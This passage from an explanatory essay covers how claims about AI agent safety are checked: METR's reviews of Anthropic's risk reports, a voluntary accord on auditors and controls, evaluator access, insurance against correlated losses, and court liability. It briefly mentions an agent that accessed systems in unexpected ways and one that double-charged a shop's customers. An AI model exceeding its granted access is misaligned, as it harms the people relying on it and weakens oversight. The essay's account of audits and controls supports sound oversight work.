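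Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same. The criticism is more credible because a reviewer whose work could be vetoed might be expected to be gentle.

METR has accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of an earlier report, covering the risk of AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic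 risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Each improvement in a model also weakens the argument that it is safe because it can't do enough damage, and someone must be ready to stop when that argument no longer holds. A safety case is less convincing if whoever wrote it also decides what happens when it fails. An airline doesn't have sole control over that decision, because the FAA can refuse it permission to fly a route. Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates a critic's complaint that the company has dropped this commitment, and the reply of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it needed the flexibility.

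METR's reviews concern catastrophes, so even a flawless one wouldn't show how often an agent breaks the shop's checkout. The owner could write a one-page safety case covering the most the agent could destroy, how the shop would notice, how long recovery took when someone last practised it, and how many similar repairs the same version had completed. It would also list the events that cancel the agent's permission to run unattended, starting with a change of model.

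### Auditors, insurers and courts

An owner can't check most of the claims a supplier makes about an agent, so someone else has to. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In early December they agreed on dates.

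| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

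The controls are relevant to unattended agents because they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access of this kind fairly describes what went wrong in July. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

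How much an auditor can see matters as much as whether the company has one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to employees'. It also argued that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money, which would avoid the conflict of interest that Shapiro found in accounting firms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

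Evaluators now have better access, but the evidence is still not public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Competitors would indeed have read that evidence, but without it readers have to trust METR's judgement where they might have checked its reasoning. This is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR has something to lose by being wrong and has shown that it will criticise the company.

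An insurer has a more direct reason to judge the risk accurately, because it pays for its mistakes. People who will never read an audit can also learn from its prices. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported that, over 25.3 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. If an insurer examined the supplier's full records and then offered the shop cheap cover for overnight repairs, the owner would have good evidence that the agent was reliable.

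Insurers can offer such cover easily only if the losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an agent. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $1 million, and will rarely pay more than $2 million. If all the shops use one model and fail together, the average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $1 billion in the other. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including AIG, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could bear a very large loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one supplier's mistake.

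Before a shop leaves an agent unattended, it should check whether its existing insurance policy pays for losses the agent causes.

Courts have so far found it easy to hold someone responsible when a company's software misleads a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, customers the repair agent charged twice would have a claim against the shop.

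The shop would find it harder to make its supplier pay. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A family that lost its photographs to a faulty agent might have a case against the agent's maker, but the shop that lost its order book could rely only on its contract with the supplier, which might limit compensation.
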